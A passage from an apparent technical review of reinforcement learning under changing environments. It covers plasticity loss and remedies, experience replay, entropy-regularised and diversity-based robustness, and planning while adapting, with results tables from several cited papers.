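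No single fix was enough in all of Lyle and colleagues' tests. But combining L2 regularisation with *layer normalisation*, which rescales the inputs to a layer's units to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, removed nearly all the loss of learning ability in their image tasks. This is good evidence that growing weights and badly scaled inputs, which can make units inactive, both contribute to the loss. The evidence that falling diversity contributes is more correlational. Resets show that early training can harm a network, but they don't show which property of the weights is responsible.

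### Continual backpropagation

Restarting a network from random weights restores its plasticity but discards everything it has learned. Continual backpropagation restarts a few units at a time and picks those that contribute least. It measures the contribution of unit $i$ by a running average,

$$u_i\leftarrow 0.99\,u_i+0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k|w_{ik}|$$

where $h_i$ is the unit's output and $w_{ik}$ its weight to unit $k$ in the next layer. A unit scores low if it is usually silent or if the next layer hardly uses it.

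After every ordinary training update, the algorithm recalculates these scores and adds one to each unit's age. Units above a minimum age become eligible for replacement. The algorithm multiplies the number of eligible units by a small fraction and adds the result to a counter. When the counter passes 1, the algorithm replaces the eligible unit with the lowest score and subtracts 1 from the counter. With a fraction of 0.00001, it replaces about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

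The replacement gets random incoming weights, like those of a new network, and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't affect the network's output at first. Its score is also zero, so the algorithm would replace it again at once if there were no minimum age.

On the 5,000th image task, the network reached its best accuracy after about 10 passes through the data, compared with about 125 for a freshly initialised one. So it had kept its ability to learn and had also benefited from earlier tasks. The ant result is less clear because the researchers always added a little L2 regularisation in that experiment. Without it, performance depended heavily on the settings. L2 alone prevented the ant's decline only when the penalty was ten times as strong, and that penalty kept the agent's policy mediocre.

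### How do the remedies compare?

*An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues, 2026) tests several remedies on a simulated four-legged robot that had already learned to walk to a goal. The robot kept learning from each new step without storing any data. After 500,000 steps, the researchers disabled a leg, moved the goals to one side or changed the friction of the floor. The table shows the average success rate over the next 1.5 million steps.

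| Method | Disabled leg | Moved goals | Changed friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 8% | 3% | 0% |
| Optimiser with limited step size | 75% | 18% | 10% |
| The same, with continual backpropagation | 70% | 25% | 15% |
| The same, with layer normalisation | 54% | 44% | 28% |
| PPO, learning in batches | 11% | 1% | 0% |

When a leg was disabled, limiting the step size was enough. Adding continual backpropagation slightly reduced the success rate, and adding layer normalisation reduced it by about 21 percentage points. After the other two changes, layer normalisation more than doubled the success rate. But the robot with layer normalisation started from a different pretrained network, which may account for some of the difference. The paper also gives the new friction coefficient as −1.8, a value no real floor can have. Each run had only one change, so the test measures how fast a network adapts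 but not whether it can still adapt after many changes.

The gains were smaller when robots handled objects. A robot arm pushing a cube to a new place reached a 78% success rate with layer normalisation, but all the methods later fell to about 20%. A humanoid with impaired joints never got above about 25%.

Dohare and colleagues had found that normalisation made the loss of plasticity worse, but this doesn't directly contradict the result for layer normalisation. They tested a kind that uses statistics from many examples, while layer normalisation uses only the current example.

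A remedy can also stop working when the network's design changes. ReDo, a popular method, resets units with little activity. It failed to restore learning in a newer type of network with layer normalisation and connections that skip layers, because it could not reliably identify the units that had stopped learning. *Measure gradients, not activations!* (2025) therefore proposes using gradients to choose which units to reset. In its review of earlier work, *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) reports that combining L2 regularisation with normalisation or periodic resets works best, which fits the view that plasticity loss has several causes. In Atari games, however, Lyle and colleagues found that L2 regularisation interfered with learning, while layer normalisation alone brought modest gains.

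### When old data help and when they mislead

Many agents store past transitions in a *replay buffer* and train on samples from it. This *experience replay* reduces forgetting and lets an agent reset its network without losing its data. But after a change, the buffer is full of transitions from the old environment. If the change comes after 500,000 steps and the buffer keeps everything, then 100,000 steps later only one in six stored transitions is from the new environment.

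Choosing samples by their error can make this worse. Suppose a transition used to be worth 8 and is now worth 3. Once the agent has learned the new value, recent records of the transition produce almost no error, while old ones produce an error of 5. If the agent samples records with large errors more often, it trains mostly on outdated ones.

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments*, propose a method called DEER to avoid this. It trains a small classifier to distinguish the latest rewards from slightly earlier ones. If the classifier succeeds well enough, DEER assumes that the environment has changed. It then estimates how much the change altered the value of each stored transition, and gives a transition from before the change the priority

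$$p=\frac{2}{1+e^{|\Delta|}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value. With no difference the priority is 1, and with a difference of 2 it is about 0.24. Among newer transitions, DEER first favours those whose value changed most. As the rewards settle, it returns to favouring large errors.

The researchers changed friction and joint damping halfway through training on four simulated control tasks. With the largest change, a running robot earned an average reward of 9,856 per episode with DEER, 8,044 with the best alternative and 5,204 with ordinary error-based sampling. Without a change, all five methods scored within 2% of one another.

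These results come from five runs with one change each. The argument for using rewards to detect changes assumes a fixed policy, but the agent's policy keeps improving, which also alters the rewards. The agent also needs good estimates of the new values to judge its old data, and it doesn't have those estimates just after a change.

### Fast and slow learning under gradual drift

Most of these tests use abrupt changes, but Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) studied drift in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*. In a simulated building, the probability that the agent's moves went wrong rose and fell in a noisy wave. In four robot tasks, the robot's mass followed a similar pattern, changing every ten episodes.

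Their agent learns *successor features*, which predict how much of each environmental feature it will encounter in future, discounting later encounters. The value of an action is the sum of these predictions, each multiplied by the reward for its feature.

The agent keeps several copies of the weights that make these predictions, arranged in a chain from fast to slow. Only the fastest copy learns directly from experience. After each update, every copy moves a little towards its neighbours, and the slower ones move less. If $\theta_k$ is the $k$-th copy, then for copies in the middle of the chain

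$$\theta_k\leftarrow\theta_k+\eta_k\bigl[g_{k-1}(\theta_{k-1}-\theta_k)+g_k(\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k)\bigr]$$

where $\eta_k$ and $g_k$ set the speed and get smaller along the chain. After a brief disturbance, the slow copies have barely moved and pull the fast one back. If the change lasts, they gradually follow.

Methods that protect old knowledge, including this chain and *elastic weight consolidation* (which penalises changes to weights that mattered earlier), did better here than resetting the last layer or using continual backpropagation. The chain with successor features did best overall, but when mass changed only mildly, the chain worked better with ordinary action values. Six or nine copies worked better than three, and larger networks without the chain still did worse.

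Chua and colleagues conclude that instability, not lost plasticity, is the main problem under drift. This agrees with Lyle and colleagues' finding that small changes to the labels did little harm. But Chua and colleagues didn't measure plasticity directly, and they ran each test only five times. Their robots' masses also kept returning to near earlier values, which favours methods that retain earlier learning. They also tested drift without a regular cycle, but those masses tended to stay within a familiar range too. The method also rules out Adam, which most agents use.

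### Does curing one failure worsen the other?

Continual backpropagation scores a network's units using only current data and can replace those with low scores. If a unit that matters only on ice is inactive on dry ground, its score falls to 1% of its former level after about 460 updates, and the algorithm may replace it before the ice returns. In Vitchutripop and colleagues' test, the robot with continual backpropagation lost the most performance while conditions stayed the same, but it was the first to recover after the goals moved.

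The conflict isn't inevitable. On the floor with constant friction, continual backpropagation with slight L2 regularisation kept the ant improving, while standard PPO lost both its skill and its ability to relearn. The chain of fast and slow weights is meant to keep old knowledge while still adapting. But no test described here puts an agent through many abrupt changes and also checks how well it still handles the earlier conditions.

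### Do these results apply to large models?

Much of the evidence comes from small networks. The ant's network had two hidden layers of 256 units. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that represents words. The models trained on 5 billion tokens (word pieces) of each of eight languages in turn, then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was new to the model, and measured how quickly the copy learned.

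At first, training on other languages usually helped with Vietnamese, but eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The two smallest got worse right after the first cycle, and a model with 83 million parameters only after the seventh. Counted in blocks of 5 billion tokens, the turning point came at about

$$1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

for a model with $P$ parameters. A model ten times as large can therefore train about 6.7 times as long before it starts to lose plasticity. The formula puts the turning point at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a billion parameters and 9 trillion for seven billion.

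The larger figures are extrapolations from eight fairly small models, and the turning point marks the start of a slow decline. Still, the researchers cite separate work in which billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of training. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when trained on all eight languages mixed together, so switching languages can't be the only cause. Inactive units, weight size and changes in the models' attention layers did not consistently track the loss of plasticity.

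Size may not help in the same way in reinforcement learning. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that large networks with all their connections showed clear signs of plasticity loss and relied on resets, while large networks with many connections removed kept learning without resets. The language tests also used fixed text, while an agent that learns by acting produces its own data. Those tests therefore can't show whether a large language model would keep its plasticity through long reinforcement learning in a changing environment.

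## Does keeping varied behaviour make an agent more resilient?

An agent that already knows several ways to do its task has less to learn when one of them stops working. But while the best one still works, the agent earns less reward whenever it uses another. To keep behaviour varied, a designer can train a single policy to act partly at random, or store several distinct behaviours and let the agent use one at a time. These two approaches have quite different drawbacks.

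### Rewarding randomness

*Entropy-regularised*, or maximum-entropy, reinforcement learning pays the agent a bonus for being unpredictable. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the agent maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(s_t))\Bigr],\qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi(s))=-\sum_a\pi(s,a)\log\pi(s,a)$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is zero if the agent always takes the same action in a state, and highest if all actions are equally likely. For two actions the maximum is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The *entropy coefficient* $\alpha$ determines how much reward the agent will give up for randomness.

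For a single decision, the best policy takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{r(a)/\alpha}$. Suppose two roads lead to town, one worth 10 per trip and the other 9. With $\alpha=1$, the agent takes the better road on 73% of trips and earns 9.73 per trip on average. With $\alpha=5$, it does so on 55% of trips and earns 9.55.

If the better road closes and the agent doesn't adapt, the agent with $\alpha=1$ still earns 2.42 per trip, while one that always took the better road earns nothing. But on average, randomising doesn't earn more than the best single road. Suppose the better road closes for the last 100 of 1,000 trips. Always taking it earns 9,000 in total, as does always taking the other road or any fixed mixture of the two. If the closure is shorter, always taking the better road earns the most, and if it is longer, always taking the other road does.

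Randomness can still help in the worst case, as the coin toss did in the section on robust planning. It can also give the agent experience of alternatives to switch to later. An agent that knows both roads and switches to the second after one failed trip would earn 9,891.

### Which disturbances does the entropy bonus cover?

Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that the entropy bonus protects against certain changes in the rewards and transition probabilities.

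For rewards, they show that maximising the entropy objective is the same as maximising the worst-case reward over a particular ambiguity set. An adversary may lower the reward of each action $a$ by an amount $d_a$, or raise it if $d_a$ is negative. With $K$ actions, and a budget just large enough to include the original rewards, a single decision has the limit

$$\sum_a e^{d_a/\alpha}\le K$$

The worst-case reward of a policy is then its expected reward plus $\alpha\mathcal{H}$, minus $\alpha\log K$. Since $\alpha\log K$ is the same for every policy, the policy that maximises expected reward plus $\alpha\mathcal{H}$ also has the highest worst-case reward.

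In the example with two roads and $\alpha=1$, the adversary's best response to the random policy is to make both roads worth 9.62. If the agent always takes the better road, the adversary can reduce the reward to 9.31. The random policy therefore raises the guaranteed minimum by about 0.31 but earns 0.27 less when nothing changes.

The protection covers only small changes. The adversary can't lower any reward by more than $\alpha\log K$, which is 0.69 here, while a closed road lowers it by 10. To cover a closure, $\alpha$ would have to be at least 14.4, and the agent would then choose between the roads almost at random.

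*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) shows that the entropy objective can also solve any other robust-reward problem with the right training reward. But the paper constructs that reward from the robust policy itself, so someone has to solve the robust problem first.

For changes in the transition probabilities, Eysenbach and Levine's result is a lower bound. If $p$ is the training environment and $\tilde p$ the changed one, then with $\alpha=1$ and positive rewards

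$$\min_{\tilde p}J(\pi;\tilde p,r)\;\ge\;T\exp\bigl(J(\pi;p,\bar r)\bigr),\qquad \bar r=\tfrac{1}{T}\log r(s,a)+\mathcal{H}[s'\mid s,a]$$

Here $\mathcal{H}[s'\mid s,a]$ is the entropy of the next state. The proof treats a change in the transitions as a change in the rewards. A run that is half as likely in the new environment contributes half as much to the expected return, as if its rewards had halved. Taking logarithms turns this ratio of probabilities into a sum over steps, so the result for rewards applies.

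The agent has to train on $\bar r$ instead of the reward the designer cares about. The reward $\bar r$ is pessimistic because one bad step affects the whole episode. If nine steps give a reward of 1 and a tenth gives 0.001, the total is about 9, but using logarithms gives about 5. Calculating $\bar r$ also requires knowing how random the environment is in each state, unless it is equally random everywhere.

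The objective also gives randomness a lot of weight. In a 1,000-step episode, a tenfold increase in one step's reward raises the objective by only 0.0023, while choosing one action by a fair coin toss raises it by 0.69. This fits Eysenbach and Levine's finding that policies become robust only when the entropy coefficient is fairly large.

The ambiguity set contains environments that don't make the usual transitions much less likely. The adversary has one budget for the whole episode and can use it for large changes in a few states or small changes in many. The budget is at least as large as the total entropy of the agent's choices, so a more random policy has a larger ambiguity set. But the measure of change becomes infinite if a transition that was possible in training becomes impossible. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a road that is certain to be closed, although people often use this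 kind of change to explain why varied behaviour helps.

### Varied behaviour is more than noise

The experiments went beyond what the theorem covers. Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then put a barrier in the way. The policy trained with an entropy bonus had learned many routes and often got past the barrier, while an ordinary policy nearly always hit it. In another task, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and they searched for the worst place to move the hole. Both policies succeeded when the shift was small, only the entropy policy succeeded at 1.5 or 2 cm, and neither succeeded at larger distances.

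They also compared the method with two algorithms that train against an adversary, testing all three in environments where the masses differed from those in training. With a large entropy coefficient, the simpler method did at least as well.

A navigation test shows why adding noise to an ordinary policy isn't enough. The agent had to pass some penalised areas early on and then cross open ground to its goal. The entropy policy acted almost predictably near the penalised areas and more randomly on the open ground, so it often got around a new obstacle there. Adding equal noise to the ordinary policy at every step could also get the agent around the obstacle, but it sent the agent into the penalised areas too.

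### A map of gaits for a damaged robot

A robot can avoid most of the drawbacks of randomness by storing alternative behaviours until it needs them. Cully, Clune and colleagues did this for a six-legged robot with 18 motors in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014). Before deployment, they searched millions of gaits in a simulator. They sorted the gaits by how much of the time each leg touched the ground, using five levels per leg, and kept the fastest gait for each combination. They found gaits for about 13,000 of the 15,625 possible combinations.

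When the robot slows down, it picks a promising gait from the map, tries it for a few seconds and measures its speed. A Gaussian process, the statistical model described earlier, then updates the predicted speeds of that gait and similar ones. If a gait that relies on a missing leg fails, the predicted speeds of other gaits that rely on that leg also fall. The robot stops searching when it finds a gait whose speed is at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted in the map.

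The table shows median walking speeds in metres per second. The comparison gait is a standard one designed by hand, which never adapts.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait found with the map |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

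For the four kinds of damage in the middle rows, recovery took a median of 8 trials and about 66 seconds. The robot did not have to walk slowly while healthy to keep these alternatives, but they required computing time before deployment and a few poor trials after the damage.

The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline because it can't respond to damage. A better comparison is the same kind of search over the gait's 36 original settings, which found no working gait. Cully and colleagues also tested a robot arm with 14 kinds of joint damage, and the arm usually recovered within 30 seconds.

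### Training for several good solutions

The gait map needs a designer to decide how behaviours may differ, such as by leg contact. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, let the agent find the differences itself. Their method, SMERL, gives the policy a label $z$ at the start of each episode, and each label becomes a separate behaviour. A second network tries to guess the label from the states that the agent visits. The agent's reward is

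$$r(s,a)+\alpha\,\mathbb{1}\bigl[R\ge R^{*}-\varepsilon\bigr]\,\bigl(\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\bigr)$$

where $q(z\mid s)$ is the probability that the second network gives the correct label, $p(z)$ is the chance of guessing it blindly, $R$ is the return of the current behaviour and $R^{*}$ the best known return. With five labels, the bonus before multiplying by $\alpha$ is zero if the network can only guess and 1.61 if it is certain. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ switches the bonus off for any behaviour whose return is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best. Without this condition, the agent could earn the bonus by doing five different useless things.

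After a change, the agent tries each behaviour for one episode and keeps the best. According to Kumar and colleagues, this should cover changes where the best policy for the new environment was within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the old one and produces the same movements in both. If a ten-minute road closes and the best remaining road takes twelve minutes, the change qualifies when $\varepsilon$ is at least two minutes. A newly slippery floor doesn't qualify, because every action now produces a different movement.

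The full guarantee also requires the agent to learn every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, or at least enough to represent them all. Ten forks with two equally good branches each already give 1,024 equally good routes, but the tests used five behaviours.

One test briefly pushed on a joint of a simulated running robot. The table shows the returns of one set of five behaviours; returns closer to zero are better.

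| Force | Behaviour that was best before the change | Best of the five | Worst of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −72 | −72 | −133 |
| 100 | −84 | −84 | −108 |
| 300 | −424 | −223 | −1,239 |
| 500 | −670 | −284 | −1,196 |
| 700 | −914 | −770 | −1,759 |
| 900 | −1,283 | −1,238 | −1,425 |

The behaviour that did best at forces of 500 and 700 was the worst of the five with no force. A designer who kept only the behaviours that did best with no force would have discarded it. Using all five equally often with no force would have lowered the agent's average return by 19 per episode, to −91.

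At a force of 500, trying all five behaviours loses about 199 compared with running the previous best behaviour five times. Switching then gains 386 in every later episode, so the first of these more than makes up the loss. At a force of 100, the search loses about 42 and brings no later gain, because the previous best behaviour is still the best.

Across three simulated robots and three kinds of change, SMERL did as well as or better than ordinary entropy-regularised training, even when both had five policies to choose from. But Kumar and colleagues repeated the training only three times, and a simpler method that always added the diversity bonus did better than SMERL in one of the nine settings and somewhat better in another.

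### Adjusting randomness to the pace of change

An agent with only one policy could act more randomly when its environment is changing and less randomly when it is stable. *Tracking Drift* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes *adaptive entropy scheduling* (AES), which does this by adjusting the entropy coefficient during training.

AES uses the agent's *temporal-difference error* as its signal of change. This error is the gap between the value the agent predicted for a state and the sum of the reward it received and the value it predicts for the next state. These errors tend to grow when a change makes old predictions wrong. AES takes the 90th percentile of their sizes in each training batch and smooths it.

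To decide how much randomness to use, Wang and colleagues bound the loss at step $t$ by

$$C_1\frac{\xi_t}{\lambda_t}+C_2\lambda_t$$

where $\xi_t$ is how far the best policy has moved since the last step, $\lambda_t$ is the entropy coefficient, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The first term is the cost of following the change too slowly, and the second is the cost of acting too randomly. The best coefficient is $\sqrt{C_1\xi_t/C_2}$, so if the environment changes four times as fast, the coefficient should double. The agent can't observe $\xi_t$, so AES sets the coefficient to the square root of the average error signal so far, within fixed limits. If the signal never understates the drift, dynamic regret over $T$ steps is at most of the order of the square root of $T$ times the signal's total.

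This theory is weaker support for random actions than it seems. The proof ties the learning rate to the entropy coefficient, and the bound's first term falls only because the agent learns faster. Removing the entropy bonus while keeping the same learning rates would make the bound smaller. The proof assumes that the agent finds out how every action would have done, so it has no need to explore. It also assumes that the learning rate never falls, so the randomness can't fall either. The published protocol for the experiments, by contrast, kept each algorithm's learning rate and changed only the entropy coefficient.

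AES was tested with four algorithms on 12 simulated tasks. With AES, soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used entropy-regularised method, took 7.7% of the training run to regain its earlier performance after abrupt changes, down from 14.0%. For PPO, the recovery time fell from 12.1% to 8.4%. The other two algorithms, SQL and MEow, improved by similar amounts.

The overall scores are less clear. This table shows them for five simulated robots, scaled so that SAC scores 1 in a stable environment. Each cell gives the score without AES, then with it.

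| Algorithm | Stable environment | Abrupt changes | Share of score lost to changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.00 → 1.24 | 0.67 → 0.87 | 33% → 30% |
| PPO | 0.88 → 0.94 | 0.66 → 0.69 | 25% → 27% |
| SQL | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.52 → 0.65 | 35% → 20% |
| MEow | 0.92 → 0.98 | 0.67 → 0.95 | 27% → 3% |

For SQL and MEow, AES greatly reduced the damage from changes. For SAC, most of the gain also appeared when nothing changed, so its original entropy setting may have been poor for these tasks. The scores also leave out the performance lost to random actions, because Wang and colleagues evaluated each policy by its average action instead of its random ones. They did not compare AES with methods that detect changes and restart.

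Another doubt is that the published formula averages the signal over the whole run, so the coefficient responds less to changes later in training. If the signal has averaged 0.1 and a change raises it to 1 for 10,000 updates, the coefficient more than doubles when the change comes after the first 10,000 updates, but rises by only about 4% when it comes after a million. For PPO, the coefficient also reaches its upper limit once the signal averages 0.01, so it may have stayed constant for much of the training.

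### When variety doesn't help

Random actions are a poor way to probe for changes. If an alternative route needs five unusual turns in a row, and the agent makes each with a probability of 10%, it completes the route about once in 100,000 episodes. An agent that has stored the route as a behaviour can test it in the next episode. Similarly, in Nguyen and Huynh's study, tests chosen to reveal particular faults found far more of them on one simulated robot than random tests did.

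Like adaptive restarts, AES can miss an improvement in an option the agent has abandoned. If a closed road reopens, the agent's predictions for the roads it uses stay accurate, so the error signal and the randomness both stay low.

Stored behaviours help only if one of them suits the new conditions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) notes that this is likely mainly for complex machines, such as humanoids and robots with many legs. A six-legged robot can walk in many ways without one of its legs, but a two-wheeled robot with a dead motor may have no other way to drive straight. In Kumar and colleagues' test, even the best of the five behaviours did little better than the previously preferred one at a force of 900. The agent then has to learn a new behaviour, with its existing ones serving only as a starting point.

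## What should an agent do while it is still adapting?

When congestion makes an ambulance service's dispatch policy outdated, the service must keep answering calls while it learns a new one. *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search* (Pettet, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce the problem of how to act after conditions change but before retraining is finished. In the paper's tests, updating a small network for new conditions took about seven minutes, while updating AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with search, took almost nine hours.

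### Combining an old policy with a new search

An agent that has a model of the new conditions can plan with it straight away. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) simulates many possible futures from the current state, mostly following the actions that look best so far. Like UCB, it gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. MCTS finds the best action given unlimited time, but its estimates of how good each action is are noisy if the agent has to stop the search early.

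The old policy has the opposite weakness. It rests on long training, but in an environment that no longer exists. Pettet and colleagues' method, PA-MCTS, takes the action with the highest weighted average of the two estimates,

$$\alpha\,Q_0(s,a)+(1-\alpha)\,\bar G_t(s,a)$$

where $Q_0$ is the value learned before the change, $\bar G_t$ is the estimate from the new search, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the old values of two actions are 8 and 6, and a short search in the new model gives 5 and 6. With $\alpha=0.5$ the agent takes the first action (6.5 against 6), and with $\alpha=0.25$ it takes the second (6 against 5.75). To choose $\alpha$, the agent tries several values in the new model with short searches and keeps the best. This took about 80 seconds.

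Pettet and colleagues tested the method on four standard tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, crossing a frozen lake with holes, walking along a cliff, and landing a spacecraft. They trained the old policy and AlphaZero's network before the change and gave every search an updated model. The table shows average scores in some of the changed conditions.

| Condition | Old policy | Search alone | AlphaZero | PA-MCTS |
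|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, gravity raised from 9.8 to 50 | 22 | 779 | 1,920 | 2,500 |
| Pole, gravity raised to 500 | 7 | 112 | 626 | 955 |
| Pole 12 times as heavy | 1,250 | 803 | 2,093 | 1,716 |
| Frozen lake, one move in three goes as intended | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Cliff, medium slipperiness | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Spacecraft, strongest wind | 113 | −119 | −253 | 113 |

PA-MCTS beat both of the methods it combines in 7 of the 17 changed conditions. In the other 10 it only matched the better one, as in the last two rows. That is still useful, because the agent doesn't know in advance which of the two will do better. AlphaZero did better than PA-MCTS with two of the heavier poles.

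The theory supports combining old values with search less strongly than the experiments do. If the old values are off by at most $\epsilon$ and the search by at most $\delta$, their weighted average is off by at most $\alpha\epsilon+(1-\alpha)\delta$. The agent picks the best action if this error is less than half the gap between the best and second-best actions. But the error limit is lowest when the agent relies entirely on the more accurate source, so it gives no reason to combine them. Combining them can still help in practice because the two errors may partly cancel out.

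Pettet and colleagues also bound $\epsilon$ in terms of how much the transition probabilities have changed. With the discount factor from their experiments, 0.99, this bound rules nothing out once about 1% of the probability has moved to a different next state. One of their corollaries, meant to let the agent check the condition using only old values, is wrong as published because its proof uses an upper bound on the gap between actions where it needs a lower bound. With $\alpha=1$, the corollary would guarantee that the outdated policy always picks the best action.

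### Caution only where the model is uncertain

PA-MCTS needs a good model of the new conditions as soon as they begin. It tolerated some error in an extra test, beating AlphaZero in most settings even though the agent's measurements of gravity were noisy. But an agent may know only that something has changed. *Act as You Learn* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes ADA-MCTS for this case. ADA-MCTS learns the new model while acting and plans cautiously wherever that model is still unreliable.

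The agent's model is a *Bayesian neural network*, which yields many plausible sets of weights instead of one. If the predictions from these sets differ for an action, the agent lacks data on that action. This *epistemic* uncertainty shrinks with experience. The network also predicts how random the outcome is, which is the *aleatoric* uncertainty that more data does not remove.

At each simulated step, the planner compares both uncertainties with those of the model from before the change. If neither has risen by more than a set threshold, the planner draws the next state from the new model. Otherwise it assumes the worst reachable next state will follow. This is more pessimistic than RATS, the risk-averse tree search described earlier, which moves probability to the worst state only as far as its cap on change allows. As data accumulate, the planner switches to ordinary planning in more of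 the tree.

Luo and colleagues tested this on a cliff, a frozen lake and a version of the RATS study's bridge with an extra hole. Before the change, a move went as intended 70% of the time. The table shows average discounted rewards after the change.

| Grid and new chance of moving as intended | MCTS, old model | RATS, old model | RATS, true new model | ADA-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff, 40% | −0.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
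| Cliff, 90% | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Cliff, 100% | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Frozen lake, 40% | −0.89 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Frozen lake, 60% | −0.30 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Frozen lake, 100% | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Bridge, 40% | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −0.64 |
| Bridge, 100% | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

ADA-MCTS did well when the floor became more slippery, and on the cliff it beat even planners that knew the true new probabilities. When the floor was no longer slippery, caution was unnecessary, and plain MCTS, still using its outdated model, did best. On the bridge, no route is entirely safe, so caution brought little benefit.

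RATS searched only three steps ahead, half as far as in its original test, because deeper searches took hours per decision. Some of ADA-MCTS's lead may therefore come from searching further ahead. ADA-MCTS was also faster, taking about 4 to 7 seconds per decision compared with 20 to 25 for RATS.

These grids also suit the method because the floor is equally slippery everywhere, so the agent can learn how risky other squares are by stepping on safe ones. Where safe actions carry no information about risky ones, a cautious agent could remain ignorant of the actions it avoids, like the robust agent that stopped trying the fast action.

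### Training takes time, and the environment keeps changing

Six seconds per decision may be fast enough for a planner that dispatches ambulances, but it is too slow for a robot that is falling over. Most tests ignore decision time because the environment waits for the agent to act. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Ding and colleagues, 2023) points out that real environments change in clock time, so they keep changing while the agent trains.

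In one example, a robot has ten seconds to learn to reach a moving box, and each policy update takes one second. If it makes an attempt every second, it sees the box ten times and can predict its position well, but it gets only one update between attempts. If it makes an attempt every three seconds, it gets three updates between attempts, but it sees the box only four times and has to predict further ahead.

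A simple calculation shows the compromise. Suppose an untrained policy loses 10 per attempt, each second of training removes a fifth of the remaining loss, and each second of waiting adds 0.5 because the environment has moved on. With $\Delta$ seconds of training between attempts,

$$\text{loss}(\Delta)\approx10\times0.8^{\Delta}+0.5\,\Delta$$

The loss is lowest, at 5.6, with about seven seconds of training. It is 8.5 with one second and 10.1 with 20 seconds. If the environment changes twice as fast, the best training time falls to about four seconds. Lee and colleagues' formula has the same pattern when change builds up in proportion to waiting time: the best training time falls with the logarithm of the environment's speed. If waiting longer adds no further change, the best choice under the formula is to train for the whole period.

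Lee and colleagues' method, ProST, forecasts what the environment will be like at the next attempt and trains the policy in that forecast environment. They tested a version for neural networks on three simulated robots whose desired direction of movement kept changing. When the direction followed a regular wave, ProST had the best average return in 12 of 15 combinations of robot and speed. When it followed real data series, ProST came first in only two of six. A regular wave is easy to forecast, which may explain much of the difference.

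One test compared five training times at a single speed of change. The second longest did about best, so more training eventually stopped helping, as the theory predicts. But one test with so few values is limited evidence.

### Staying safe while relearning

An agent that earns little reward while adapting can make up for it later, but it often can't undo damage it causes. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that has to adapt to new terrain and worn parts, remember how to cross terrain it has seen before, and never tip over in the meantime.

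In the first of three test environments, a two-legged running robot has to stay below 3.2 metres per second while it repeatedly loses and regains its front or back leg. In the second, a four-legged robot with a speed limit loses two legs at a time. Conditions in both change every million steps. In the third, a robot arm with a coffee mug in its way closes a tap, pushes a button and shuts a drawer, then repeats all three tasks. The cost is the number of steps above the speed limit for the legged robots, and the tilt of the mug for the arm.

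Coursey and colleagues compared eight methods. One is plain PPO, and three add a safety constraint (CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID). Two try to prevent forgetting, one by replaying old experience and the other by protecting important weights through elastic weight consolidation (EWC). The last two are their own and build on EWC. Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward, while CF-EWC protects weights less if the behaviour they supported had a high cost.

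The table shows results for the running robot and the arm. "Forgetting" is the drop in performance when a task returns, as a share of the agent's original gain from learning it. Experience replay ran out of memory in the arm experiments.

| Method | Robot: reward | Robot: forgetting | Robot: cost | Arm: success | Arm: forgetting | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
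| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 12% | 0.03 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | −0.62 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.17 | 667 | – | – | – |
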